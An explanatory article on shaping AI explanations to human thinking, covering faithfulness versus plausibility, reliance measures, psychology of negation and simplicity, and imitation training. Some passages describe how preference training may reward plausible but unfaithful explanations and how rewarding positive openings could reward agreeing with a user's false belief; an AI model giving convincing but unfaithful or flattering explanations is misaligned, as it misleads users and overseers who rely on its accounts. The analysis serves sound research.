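# Training AI explanations to fit how people think: benefits and risks

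## What does it mean to fit an explanation to human thinking?

An AI explanation is an account of why an AI system produced a particular output, such as why it refused a loan or chose one diagnosis over another. Researchers in explainable AI have long presented these accounts as scores and charts. Large language models can also write them in ordinary prose, and developers can train the models to explain in ways people find natural, with a few familiar reasons stated briefly. Such an explanation may help a reader judge the answer, or it may only make the answer easier to accept.

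Suppose, for example, that a bank adds up points for 22 factors and lends to anyone who reaches 600. One applicant gets 570 and is refused. The bank could send her the full list of factors, with the points she gained or lost on each compared with someone who just passes.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age of car | −21 |
| Debt relative to income | −15 |
| Two missed payments last year | −12 |
| Nineteen other factors, listed one by one | +18 in total |
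| **Sum** | **−30** |

Or the bank could write: "Your debts are high for your income, and you missed two payments last year." Most applicants would probably prefer this letter. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Human-friendly Explanations* recommends giving lay readers one to three reasons, and keeping complete lists for people who are debugging a model or have a legal duty to name every factor. Both reasons are real, but the letter omits the car, which lost her the most points. If she brings her debts and payment record up to the passing level, she gains 27 points and reaches 597, and the bank refuses her again.

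Lending rules already deal with this problem. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on credit refusals, *Comment for 1002.9*, warns that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. It also forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection to credit the applicant cannot see, such as "age of automobile". A letter with three reasons would satisfy both points. The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on the opposite failing, in the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might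 be.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The bank's letter does well on plausibility, or how convincing and sensible an explanation seems to a person, but less well on faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reports what actually determined the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, they wrote, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome.

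Legibility is how easily a person can follow an explanation and use it to check the answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used the word for reasoning that is "clear and easy to check", whether or not the model reached its answer that way. A worked sum, for example, can let a reader confirm an answer that the model found by another method. Other researchers measure only how easy the reasoning is to follow. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, graded a model's written reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether a person could follow it, and a confused or mistaken argument can still earn full marks. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts length, repetition and changes of direction, and tests whether a weaker model can pick up the reasoning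 partway and finish it. A high legibility score therefore doesn't always mean readers can catch errors.

Correctness is a property of the answer. The refusal was correct, judged by outcome, if the applicant would have failed to repay the loan. Each of the four properties can occur without the others, as these further invented refusals show.

| Only this holds | The explanation | Why the other three fail |
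|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | "People who change jobs as often as you do tend to fall behind." | The model gives job changes no weight, the applicant cannot check the claim, and she would have repaid. |
| Faithfulness | A printout of every calculation in the neural network that scored her | Nobody can follow it or find it convincing, and she would have repaid. |
| Legibility | "Your debt payments of €900 a month exceed your income of €2,400." | Anyone can follow this and see that it is false. The model made no such comparison, and she would have repaid. |
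| Correctness | "Refused under code 7b. For code 7b, see code 7b." | The text convinces nobody, reports nothing about the model and gives her nothing to check. She would have defaulted. |

Mixed cases are more common and more harmful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. The model cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels but actually relies on the number of days since the last appointment. A doctor who finds the cited factors medically sensible has no reason to look further.

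The reverse happened with a real model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, a case that Weld and Bansal (2018) retell in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*. The model's designers had built it so that people could see how much each factor contributed, and it showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. This explanation accurately reported what the model had learned, but any physician would find it absurd. When the researchers checked the data, they concluded that asthma patients usually got fast, aggressive treatment for lung problems, which kept more of them alive. The model would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had such care. The explanation was useful because its implausibility led the researchers to check the data.

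An explanation can improve people's decisions while reporting nothing true about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg described an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the outputs with better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words played no part in producing the output. So better decisions are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Readers' ratings are not evidence either, because readers cannot see the computation and can only judge how sensible the explanation seems. Researchers use indirect tests instead, but these rest on different assumptions and can disagree. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

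### Whose thinking?

In psychology, "cognitive style" usually refers to how individuals differ. *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests* defines it as a person's stable attitudes, preferences or habitual strategies in perceiving, remembering, learning and solving problems. Someone with a holistic style tends to take in information as a whole, while someone with an analytic style works through the parts. The phrase can also cover tendencies that most people share. Molnar's chapter, which condenses Tim Miller's psychology-focused survey of explanation, lists several, such as settling for one or two causes.

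The two senses lead to different training targets. A developer who aims at shared tendencies can train one model for everybody. Two possible targets are typicality (how closely a reason or wording resembles what people usually encounter) and affirmation-first ordering (stating what is the case before what is not). To fit individual differences, a developer has to learn something about each user and vary the explanation accordingly.

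The evidence that individual differences matter is mixed. Much of it concerns need for cognition, a measure of how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people low on this measure were more likely to rely too much on an AI system. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) cites findings that rational thinkers seek explanations more actively than intuitive ones. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide eight loan requests each, with various kinds of AI help. They found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people low and high in need for cognition, and suggest that these differences may fade as tasks get more complex.

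### Where the explanations come from

The bank's points list is a simple feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. The scores are exact for a model that only adds up points, but they are estimates for a neural network. Two common methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around a single input, and SHAP, which divides the output among the features using a rule from game theory. Jacovi and Goldberg treat such scores as claims that researchers can test, since deleting the words with the highest scores ought to change the output.

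A self-explanation is a model's ordinary-language account of why it produced an output. Agarwal and colleagues include in this category step-by-step reasoning, lists of the words that mattered most, and statements of what change to the input would have altered the answer. The model generates this text much as it generates any other, and nothing in that process guarantees that the account matches the computation behind the answer.

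Preference training tunes a model towards outputs that people prefer, or that a reward model fitted to their choices scores highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. Agarwal and colleagues argue that RLHF favours plausibility, because human raters reward whatever seems coherent to them, and that it could work against faithfulness. They did not test this argument experimentally.

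### Exploit or protect?

Weld and Bansal raised the underlying question several years earlier. They were discussing the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's finding that people prefer an explanation with one clause to one with two, even when the longer one is more probable. They asked whether the main purpose of an AI explanation is to get a person to accept the computer's conclusion, perhaps with a simple and plausible but unlikely story, or to teach the person what is most likely true. They also asked whether an explanation system should "exploit human limitations" or protect people from them.

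A short explanation can exploit how people think or help them. The bank's two-reason letter exploits the applicant's readiness to accept familiar reasons. A three-reason letter that includes the car is nearly as short, and it keeps her from wasting a year fixing the wrong problems in her finances.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue, because people explain things for various purposes, such as learning, teaching, assigning blame and persuading, and plausibility is an incentive of whoever does the explaining. Agarwal and colleagues are more permissive and think whether to pursue it should depend on the use. In their example, a student asks for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, and a faithful report of that would teach the student nothing, whereas showing that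 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 would. The example is persuasive, but it depends on the student being able to do the multiplication. The epilepsy doctor has no comparable way to check which data the model used, so a plausible explanation is much riskier in that case.

Weld and Bansal proposed making explanations interactive, so that users can ask for more detail until they are satisfied. This would help an applicant who suspects that something is missing, but it would do little for one who is already satisfied with the short letter.

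### Measuring what people do with an explanation

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so one can occur without the other. A programmer may doubt a coding assistant and still use its code to save time. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right. Overreliance means following an AI system when it is wrong, measured as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting it when it is right, measured as the share of correct outputs that people reject.

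Suppose an AI system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One group of people sees its answers with a plain explanation, and then a similar group sees the same answers with a more convincing one. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gets the right one.

| | Plain explanation | More convincing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 80 |
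| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Cases decided correctly | 76 + 5 = 81 | 80 + 1 = 81 |
| Underreliance | 4 of 80 = 5% | 0 of 80 = 0% |
| Overreliance | 15 of 20 = 75% | 19 of 20 = 95% |

A study that reported only accuracy would find no effect, even though people now catch one of the system's errors instead of five. They also distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well, as shown by the gap between their acceptance rates for the two, which has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5.

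The two explanations tie at 81 only when the system is right 80% of the time. If it is right in a share *p* of cases and people keep accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, their accuracy is 0.95*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*) with the plain explanation and *p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) with the convincing one. On harder cases, where the system is right 60% of the time, they decide 67 in 100 correctly with the plain explanation and 62 with the convincing one. When the system is right 90% of the time, they decide 88 in 100 correctly with the plain explanation and 90.5 with the convincing one. So a developer who tests a persuasive style on easy cases could see it improve accuracy there, then reduce accuracy on hard ones.

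The overall rate at which people follow the AI is no better a guide than accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They get everything right if they override only its errors, but just a third right if they override only its correct answers. Even so, of the 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 underreliance.

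Researchers also disagree about which cases to count. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might have made the same mistake alone, in which case the AI changed nothing. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases where the person's own recommendation differs from the AI's. This isolates the AI's influence, but the experimenter must know what the person would have decided unaided. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review do ask for a decision before showing the AI's advice. Counting every wrong answer the person accepts is more practical for measuring how many of the system's errors get past the person who is supposed to catch them. This broader measure also works for comparing explanations. If similar people see the same cases, mistakes they would have made without the AI should be about equally common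 in both groups, so those mistakes cannot easily account for a rise from 75% to 95%.

All these measures suit loan decisions better than chatbot advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or concern a matter of opinion. In those cases, the experimenter must first decide what counts as accepting a wrong answer.

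## Which habits do people bring to explanations?

Psychologists have studied several widely shared habits that bear on how an AI model should word its reasons. People recognise and believe typical things more easily than odd ones. They usually process affirmative statements faster than negative ones. In some experiments, but not all, they prefer explanations with one cause to those with several. Explanations that fit these habits save readers effort, but the same fit can make a wrong explanation more attractive. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with short sentences, invented diseases and simple rules, so it only suggests how people will respond to a page of reasoning from a language model.

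### Typical reasons and unusual causes

People are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) describes a 1974 theory by Smith and colleagues that would explain this. In this theory, people first compare a thing with the category on all its features, including merely characteristic ones, such as perching in trees. They check the defining features separately only if the first comparison is inconclusive. A penguin takes longer to confirm because it needs this second check, while a robin doesn't.

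A typical reason probably saves readers similar work. The loan applicant can see at once why a bank would care about her debts, but not why it would care about the age of her car.

Resemblance becomes a problem when people use it to judge probability, a habit that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the representativeness heuristic. In their best-known demonstration, from 1983, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then decided whether she was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so

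Pr(bank teller and feminist | description) ≤ Pr(bank teller | description).

If 20 out of 1,000 women who fit a description are bank tellers, at most 20 can be feminist bank tellers. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge that such a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The word "and" may partly explain the fallacy, because in everyday speech it can add groups together. For example, a party for "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Still, researchers have found the fallacy in many settings, even among people with statistical training.

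Typical details can make an explanation more convincing but less likely to be true. Suppose a model is explaining why a shop closed. "Sales fell after a supermarket opened nearby" is a more satisfying story than "Sales fell", but it adds a claim that could be false. Readers can't tell whether the supermarket exists from how familiar the story feels.

People also fill gaps in the evidence with whatever is typical. Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* describes a puzzle about a patient with abnormal blood alanine. A disease called Vellereum always causes abnormal alanine. Another, Pythium, always causes both abnormal alanine and abnormal valine, but the valine result has not come back. If the two diseases are equally common, the evidence favours neither, yet people reliably prefer Vellereum. One proposal, which has some experimental support, is that they guess the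 valine is normal because abnormal levels are rare, and then treat their guess as evidence.

People often explain events by their unusual causes rather than their ordinary ones. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 social science publications and counts abnormality among the things that guide people when they select one or two causes from many. A forest fire may need both lightning and dry leaves, but people usually name the lightning, because the leaves were also there on the days when nothing burned. Miller also stresses that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The comparison helps determine which cause stands out.

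Typicality mostly affects what people believe happened, while abnormality mostly affects which of the known causes they mention. The same reason can be both typical and abnormal. For example, missed payments are a typical reason for refusing a loan, but they are unusual among successful applicants. The age of an applicant's car may be just as unusual among successful applicants, but it is not a reason most people would expect.

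Kirfel and colleagues found in 2022 that even when people knew all the causes, they preferred to cite the abnormal one if the outcome needed both causes, but the normal one if either was enough. For example, if an alarm sounds only when an employee and an outsider are both in a room, people would tend to blame the outsider. If either person alone can set it off, they would tend to name the employee. A model trained always to cite the abnormal cause would therefore sometimes sound odd.

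An unusual event can also draw attention away from the real cause. Thorstad and Wolff (2016) had a man stand at the back of a lift and move his hands apart whenever the doors began to close. Each time, a hidden confederate outside pressed the button to reopen the doors. When the researchers later asked the other passengers whether anything had happened, most of their explanations credited the man. Without him there, they might have suspected the call button or an electrical fault. They became more sceptical on reflection. Their ratings of how far they had felt "for a moment" that the man was responsible ranged from "somewhat" to "very much so", but their ratings of what they finally concluded were closer to "somewhat". Readers may never reconsider an explanation that matches their first impression.

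### What is the case, and what is not

In the classic experiments on negation, people compare a sentence with a picture. In Clark and Chase's 1972 version, the picture shows a star above a cross or a cross above a star. Participants read a sentence such as "The star is not above the cross" and press a key for true or false. They usually take longer to judge negative sentences than affirmative ones.

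Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Negative Sentences*, trace one explanation back to the psychologist Peter Wason. On this account, readers first check the positive statement inside the negative one, and then reverse their answer. Let *m* be the extra time people need when a statement does not match the picture, and *r* the time they need to reverse an answer. If the star is above the cross, the account predicts these delays:

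| Sentence | Steps | Answer | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The star is above the cross. | The statement matches. | True | 0 |
| The cross is above the star. | The statement does not match. | False | *m* |
| The star is not above the cross. | "The star is above the cross" matches, so reverse. | False | *r* |
| The cross is not above the star. | "The cross is above the star" does not match, so reverse. | True | *m* + *r* |

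True negatives should be slowest of all. Several experiments have found them slower than false negatives, but others have found the reverse. Wang and colleagues explain the reverse result by a second method, in which readers work out directly what the negative sentence means. Since one symbol is always on top, "The cross is not above the star" must mean that the star is above the cross. If this translation takes time *n*, true negatives take *n* and false ones take *n* + *m*, so true negatives are faster.

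The method people use depends partly on how much time they have. Barbara Tversky (1975) presented the sentence and the picture either together or one after the other. When they appeared together, the timings suggested that at least some participants checked the positive statement first. When the sentence came five seconds earlier, participants judged negatives as quickly as affirmatives, presumably because they had already translated the negatives.

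It also matters how many possibilities a negative statement leaves open. A door that is not closed is open, but a coat that is not red could be almost any colour. Mayo and colleagues found signs that people kept the positive statement ("the coat is red") in mind only when the negative was open-ended, as in the coat example. "Your income was not the reason" is also open-ended, because it would leave the applicant in the bank example with 21 other possible factors.

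Wang and colleagues showed that a preceding question can also change how people read a negative. Their participants saw a picture of two objects, such as a peeled apple and an unpeeled banana. Some trials asked "Is the apple peeled?" and answered "It isn't", while others asked "Which one isn't peeled?" and answered "The apple". Both answers make the same claim, but the yes-or-no question draws attention to the possibility that the apple is peeled. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 34 fell into groups whose timings suggested the positive-first method after yes-or-no questions, but no group showed that pattern after "which one" questions. Negatives still took longer than affirmatives after both kinds of question, and participants judged 88% of negatives correctly, compared with 96% of affirmatives.

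Other contexts come closer to making negative sentences as easy to understand as affirmative ones. Wason reported in 1965 that people handled a negative sentence faster when it described an exception, such as the one circle that differs from seven others. Glenberg and colleagues later put negative sentences into short stories. In one, a woman wonders whether a dark or a light couch would look best, and readers then learn that the couch was not black. Readers understood this sentence as easily as the affirmative version, but found it harder when the woman had been wondering about the couch's material instead.

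A brief cue is not enough to remove the extra time people take to read negative sentences. *Contrary to Expectations* (Albu, Tsaregorodtseva and Kaup, 2021) reports four experiments with sentences like "Contrary to expectations, John hasn't eaten the soup", in which the opening phrase did nothing to reduce that extra time. In a fifth experiment, with 67 people in the analysis, a short story explained that John's parents had left food in the fridge and expected him to eat the soup. The extra time then disappeared. Some of this gain could have come from repetition, because the story had already used the words "eat the soup". A sixth experiment kept the story without those words and put back "contrary to expectations" and similar phrases. The gap between negatives and affirmatives shrank again, but mainly because the phrases slowed readers down on affirmative sentences. The evidence that a story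 makes negatives themselves easier to read is therefore weaker than the fifth experiment alone would suggest.

A negative makes sense in an AI explanation when it addresses something the reader already has in mind. A patient who fears a fracture needs to hear "It isn't broken", but the same sentence would be puzzling in a report on a sore throat. When the reader has no such expectation, an affirmative statement is usually quicker to read and harder to misunderstand.

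Just as people prefer affirmatives, they tend to look for confirmation when they test ideas, and this causes errors. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes another of Wason's experiments, in which participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. They could propose other sequences, and the experimenter told them whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers go up. Someone who suspects that they go up by two may try 3, 5, 7, hear that it fits, and feel confirmed. Trying 1, 2, 7, which also fits, would have exposed the mistake. Readers could make a similar mistake if an explanation gives only the reasons for its conclusion and omits the evidence against it.

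### Does the order matter?

The experiments compared negative sentences with affirmative ones, not one order of sentences with another, so they don't show that an explanation should put its affirmative statements first. Affirmation-first ordering also includes putting points in favour of a conclusion before points against it, which need not involve negation. For example, "Your income fell last year" counts against giving someone a loan, but it is an affirmative sentence.

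There is little direct evidence about order, and it does not clearly favour putting the affirmation first. Dudschig, Kaup and colleagues (2021) summarise two relevant sets of experiments in *The Processing of Negation and Polarity*. In one, Crible studied sentences whose second half contradicts what the first half leads people to expect, as in "She is a bad cook, but her dessert was delicious". These are normally harder to read than sentences that turn out as expected. The difference was smaller when the first half contained a negative, perhaps because the negative led readers to expect a contrast, so starting with a negative can sometimes help. In the other, Zevakhina and Prigorkina found that whether the "if" clause came first or second in conditional promises and threats made no difference to how often people read "if" as "only if".

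Mental-model theories also give a reason to start with the facts. They hold that people understand a statement by imagining the possibilities it allows. To follow "I would have made friends if I had gone to the party", people have to imagine both that the speaker went to the party and that she missed it. They seem to avoid this extra work when they write. In one experiment, participants who wrote diary entries about fictional events produced twice as many explanations about what had happened as about what would have happened otherwise. This finding concerns which explanations people produce, though, and factual explanations can contain several negatives, as in "I have no friends here because I didn't go to the party."

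Order can matter in longer accounts. In their research on jurors' decisions in the 1980s, Pennington and Hastie found that people build stories to make sense of evidence, and that the stories can change with the order in which the evidence arrives. Designers therefore have reason to test the order of an explanation, but also to be cautious, because an order that helps readers build a coherent story will do so even when the story is false. A useful test would, unlike the experiments on negation, show readers the same points in both orders, for both right and wrong answers.

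An affirmation-first answer opens with what is true, even if that means disagreeing with the user. Suppose someone with a cold asks a chatbot, "Antibiotics will clear this up, won't they?" An affirmation-first answer could be, "Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act on bacteria, so they won't help." "Yes, antibiotics are a good idea" is affirmative too, but it affirms the user's belief instead of the facts. A training method that rewarded any positive-sounding opening would also reward this kind of agreement.

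### One cause or several?

The best-known evidence that people like simple explanations comes from Lombrozo's 2007 experiments, which used invented illnesses so that participants could not rely on medical knowledge. Lim (2018) describes a typical problem in *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?* An alien has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Participants learned how common each illness was and then chose the most satisfying explanation.

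When one illness and the combination of two were equally likely, most people in Lombrozo's study chose the single illness. A majority chose the combination only when it was ten times as likely. Suppose, for example, that 1 alien in 1,000 has Tritchet's syndrome, 1 in 10 has Morad's disease and 1 in 20 has a Humel infection. If the last two occur independently, 1 alien in 200 (10 × 20) has both. The combination is then five times as common as Tritchet's syndrome, but the results suggest that most people would still choose Tritchet's.

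The preference for simple explanations can also distort people's memory. Participants who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overstate how often they had seen the illness it involved. They overstated it more when they had to explain the symptoms before recalling the frequencies, which suggests that explaining contributed to the mistake.

Simplicity is nevertheless a reasonable guide when people know little else. Suppose Cheryl has nausea, weight gain and fatigue. Pregnancy would explain all three. A stomach virus, a lack of exercise and mononucleosis could also explain them together, but if each cause is fairly rare, the combination is much rarer. People also seem to rely on simplicity less when they have better information. Participants who saw the probability of each explanation chose the likelier one, even if it involved two causes. A model could therefore give a simple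 explanation along with its likelihood compared with the alternatives. Miller warns, though, that people find statistics unsatisfying as explanations unless a cause accompanies them.

A longer explanation can be simpler if it leaves fewer causes unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo gave people a choice between explanations with fewer causes overall and explanations with fewer unexplained causes. For example, reduced appetite and insomnia could explain a patient's weight loss and fatigue, but both causes are themselves unexplained. Adding that depression caused the reduced appetite and insomnia makes three causes, of which only the depression is unexplained. Participants favoured this longer kind of explanation more often than the probabilities justified, and showed no preference for fewer causes overall. Cutting the sentence about depression would save words but make the explanation less simple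 in the sense that people seem to care about.

One study of ordinary explanations found that people preferred complex ones. The researchers had 235 people each rate one of 24 answers to eight questions from *Explain Like I'm Five*, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations. Answers that seemed more complex got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.49. Ratings also correlated with the number of separate starting causes (0.64) and the number of words (0.60). These correlations don't establish what caused the ratings, since a better writer might both find more causes and explain them more clearly.

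The researchers therefore ran a controlled version with 90 people and six questions, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. For each question they wrote two explanations with different causes and a third that joined the two together. The combined explanation scored higher than the average of its parts on all six questions, and 75 of the 90 participants gave the combined versions higher ratings overall. It scored statistically significantly higher than the better of its two parts on only three questions. But adding causes never lowered the rating, even when the combined explanation had more causes than people had said a good answer needed.

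One of the causes given in the Chinese example was that people were living longer and the death rate was falling. The researchers pointed out that the death rate had risen slightly since the policy began. Participants were judging whether the text was a good explanation and seem to have taken its claims as true. This may be the main danger of longer explanations from AI systems, because each additional cause can make the outcome seem more inevitable while giving the reader another claim to check.

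The different tasks probably account for much of the disagreement with Lombrozo. Her participants diagnosed an alien's illness and knew that either explanation would fully produce the symptoms, so a second illness added nothing. The readers of the forum answers were judging accounts of complicated events, where one cause might not seem enough. Lim proposes a more general rule, the complexity-matching hypothesis, that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. He reports support for it from studies in which participants predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, wrote explanations and evaluated other people's. He also found a similar pattern in data from Amazon.com. If he is right, a fixed limit of one or two reasons will suit some questions but irritate people who ask others.

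A third line of evidence comes closer to machine learning. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people about rules that algorithms had learned from data. A short rule might classify a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, and a longer one if it has broad gills, one ring, a smooth stalk above the ring and a brown spore print. In the experiment on length, participants made 1,002 of the judgments by choosing the more plausible rule from a pair. The researchers chose pairs that were mostly similar in accuracy and number of cases covered. They measured the link between length and plausibility with a rank correlation that runs from −1, if shorter rules always seem more plausible, to 1, if longer ones always do.

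| What the rules predicted | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of traffic accidents in a country | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in a city | 184 | 0.20 |
| Whether a film got good ratings | 160 | −0.01 |
| Whether a mushroom is edible | 250 | 0.37 |

Shorter rules had no advantage on any topic. The preference for longer rules was statistically significant for cities and mushrooms. However, the mushroom result comes from only ten pairs of rules and could reflect something peculiar to those pairs.

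Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected the conjunction fallacy. A list of typical features makes a rule resemble the thing it describes, much as "feminist" makes the bank teller resemble Linda. They repeated the experiment with a harder entry test to make sure participants understood that "and" requires every condition to hold. The correlation for cities fell from 0.20 to −0.03, but the correlation for mushrooms fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. Misreading "and" may therefore explain some of the preference. However, the share of people who failed the entry test also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the remaining participants may simply have been more careful.

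In a further experiment, participants saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered. They tended to find rules more plausible when the percentage was higher (a correlation of 0.24), but plausibility had no significant link to the number of films. In one pair, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other for 29 of 55 (53%). The extra percentage point means very little with so few films. Longer rules often cover fewer cases but fit them more closely, so readers who focus on the percentage may choose longer rules for a bad reason.

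Readers' prior knowledge also seems to affect how much detail they want. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite an experiment by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models easier to understand for data on labour agreements, which the researchers expected them to know about, and smaller models easier for data on contact lenses. In an earlier study, doctors rejected a medical program's rules as too short. They preferred a display that gave every factor a weight and separated factors supporting the diagnosis from those against it. This display resembles the full points list that the bank's applicant would probably find unhelpful.

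Short explanations still have advantages when people have to use them. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) found that people gave more wrong answers, responded more slowly and were less confident when models were larger. The experiment tested whether people could apply what they had read, not which model they found more plausible. The evidence for brevity is stronger in this kind of test than in studies of what people like.

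A short explanation can also make people reject a correct answer if it leaves out a cause they are likely to think of. Suppose an AI system predicts that a driver is over the alcohol limit and explains that he drank six units. A reader may remember that food slows the absorption of alcohol, imagine that the driver drank with a large meal, and conclude that the system is wrong. Adding "and he had not eaten" to the explanation would remove this objection. In reasoning experiments, people who are told "If there was a lightning storm, there was a forest fire" and then told that there was a storm readily infer that there was a fire. Far fewer do so when the experimenter also mentions that a fire needs dry leaves.

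Extra material can make an explanation more convincing even when it explains nothing. Lombrozo describes experiments in which people judged good and bad explanations of psychological findings, with irrelevant neuroscience added to some of the explanations. Non-experts could usually tell good from bad, but the neuroscience made the bad explanations seem better. Later work found that both the added length and the references to the brain contributed to this effect. She suggests people are using a reasonable rule of thumb, since longer explanations usually contain more information. A language model can add length without adding information, which makes this rule less reliable.

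### Feeling that one understands

Many of these experiments asked people how satisfying, plausible or good an explanation seemed. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth gives reason to doubt that such ratings measure understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, cylinder locks and helicopters. Most thought they understood them fairly well. Their ratings fell after they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each device worked, and fell again after they tried to answer a specific question, such as how to pick the lock or how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards. After reading an expert's explanation, they judged that their original understanding had been shallow, but that they now understood the device much better.

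The illusion also occurs with natural processes, such as tides and rainbows, and with government policies. It is weaker or absent for facts, procedures and stories. People usually know whether they can name a capital city, but they can easily mistake a general idea of what a machine does for knowledge of how it works. Readers can make the same mistake with an explanation of an AI system's decision, because it often describes in familiar terms a process they have never had to work through.

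Trying to explain something can help people learn it, as well as show them gaps in their understanding. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which 13- and 14-year-olds studied a text about the circulatory system. Some explained it to themselves as they read, while others read it twice. Those who explained it did better on a later test, even though many of their explanations were wrong. But trying to explain an AI system may be less effective at showing people what they don't understand. Cadario and colleagues (2021) asked people to explain how a doctor decides whether a mark on the skin might be cancerous, and most realised that they understood less than they had thought. Explaining how an AI system makes the same decision did less to correct their overconfidence.

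People can therefore like an explanation more without understanding it better. Warren and colleagues (2023) tested this with a system that predicts whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Some users read causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank many units". Others read counterfactual explanations, which described how drinking less would have kept him within the limit. The users who read counterfactuals reported more satisfaction and trust than those who read causal explanations, but they were no better at predicting the system's decisions in new cases.

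## How does training make explanations more human-like?

A language model starts out as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers can then teach it to explain itself in two main ways. They can train it to imitate existing explanations, or they can ask people to choose between explanations and train it towards the ones people chose. Most chatbots go through both. The model learns what explanations usually look like and which ones people pick, but neither method, in its standard form, compares the explanation with the computation behind the answer.

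### Imitating explanations that people wrote

An early example is *e-SNLI*, a dataset that Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built from 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The explanation for this pair is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

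The researchers hired 6,325 online workers to write these explanations. Each worker saw the two sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation that reused at least half of them. The workers were therefore justifying an answer someone else had supplied rather than reporting how they would have reached it.

The first model in the study predicted a label and then wrote an explanation one word at a time. Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

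total loss = *w* × label loss + (1 − *w*) × explanation loss

The explanation loss adds up −log *p* for every word the worker wrote, where *p* is the probability the model gave that word after reading the earlier ones. The loss falls as the worker's wording becomes more probable, so it rewards similarity to what the worker wrote. But text can resemble a good explanation and still be wrong. One generated explanation of 20 words would have been correct if a single word had been different.

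The model chose the right label about 84% of the time, almost exactly as often as a similar model that gave no explanations. The researchers read its explanations for 80 correctly labeled test cases and judged only 35% correct. In a second design, the model wrote the explanation first and chose the label from the explanation alone. The best version got 64% of its explanations right, but its label accuracy fell to about 82%. Current models write far better explanations than these small networks did, but fine-tuning on examples still works much the same way.

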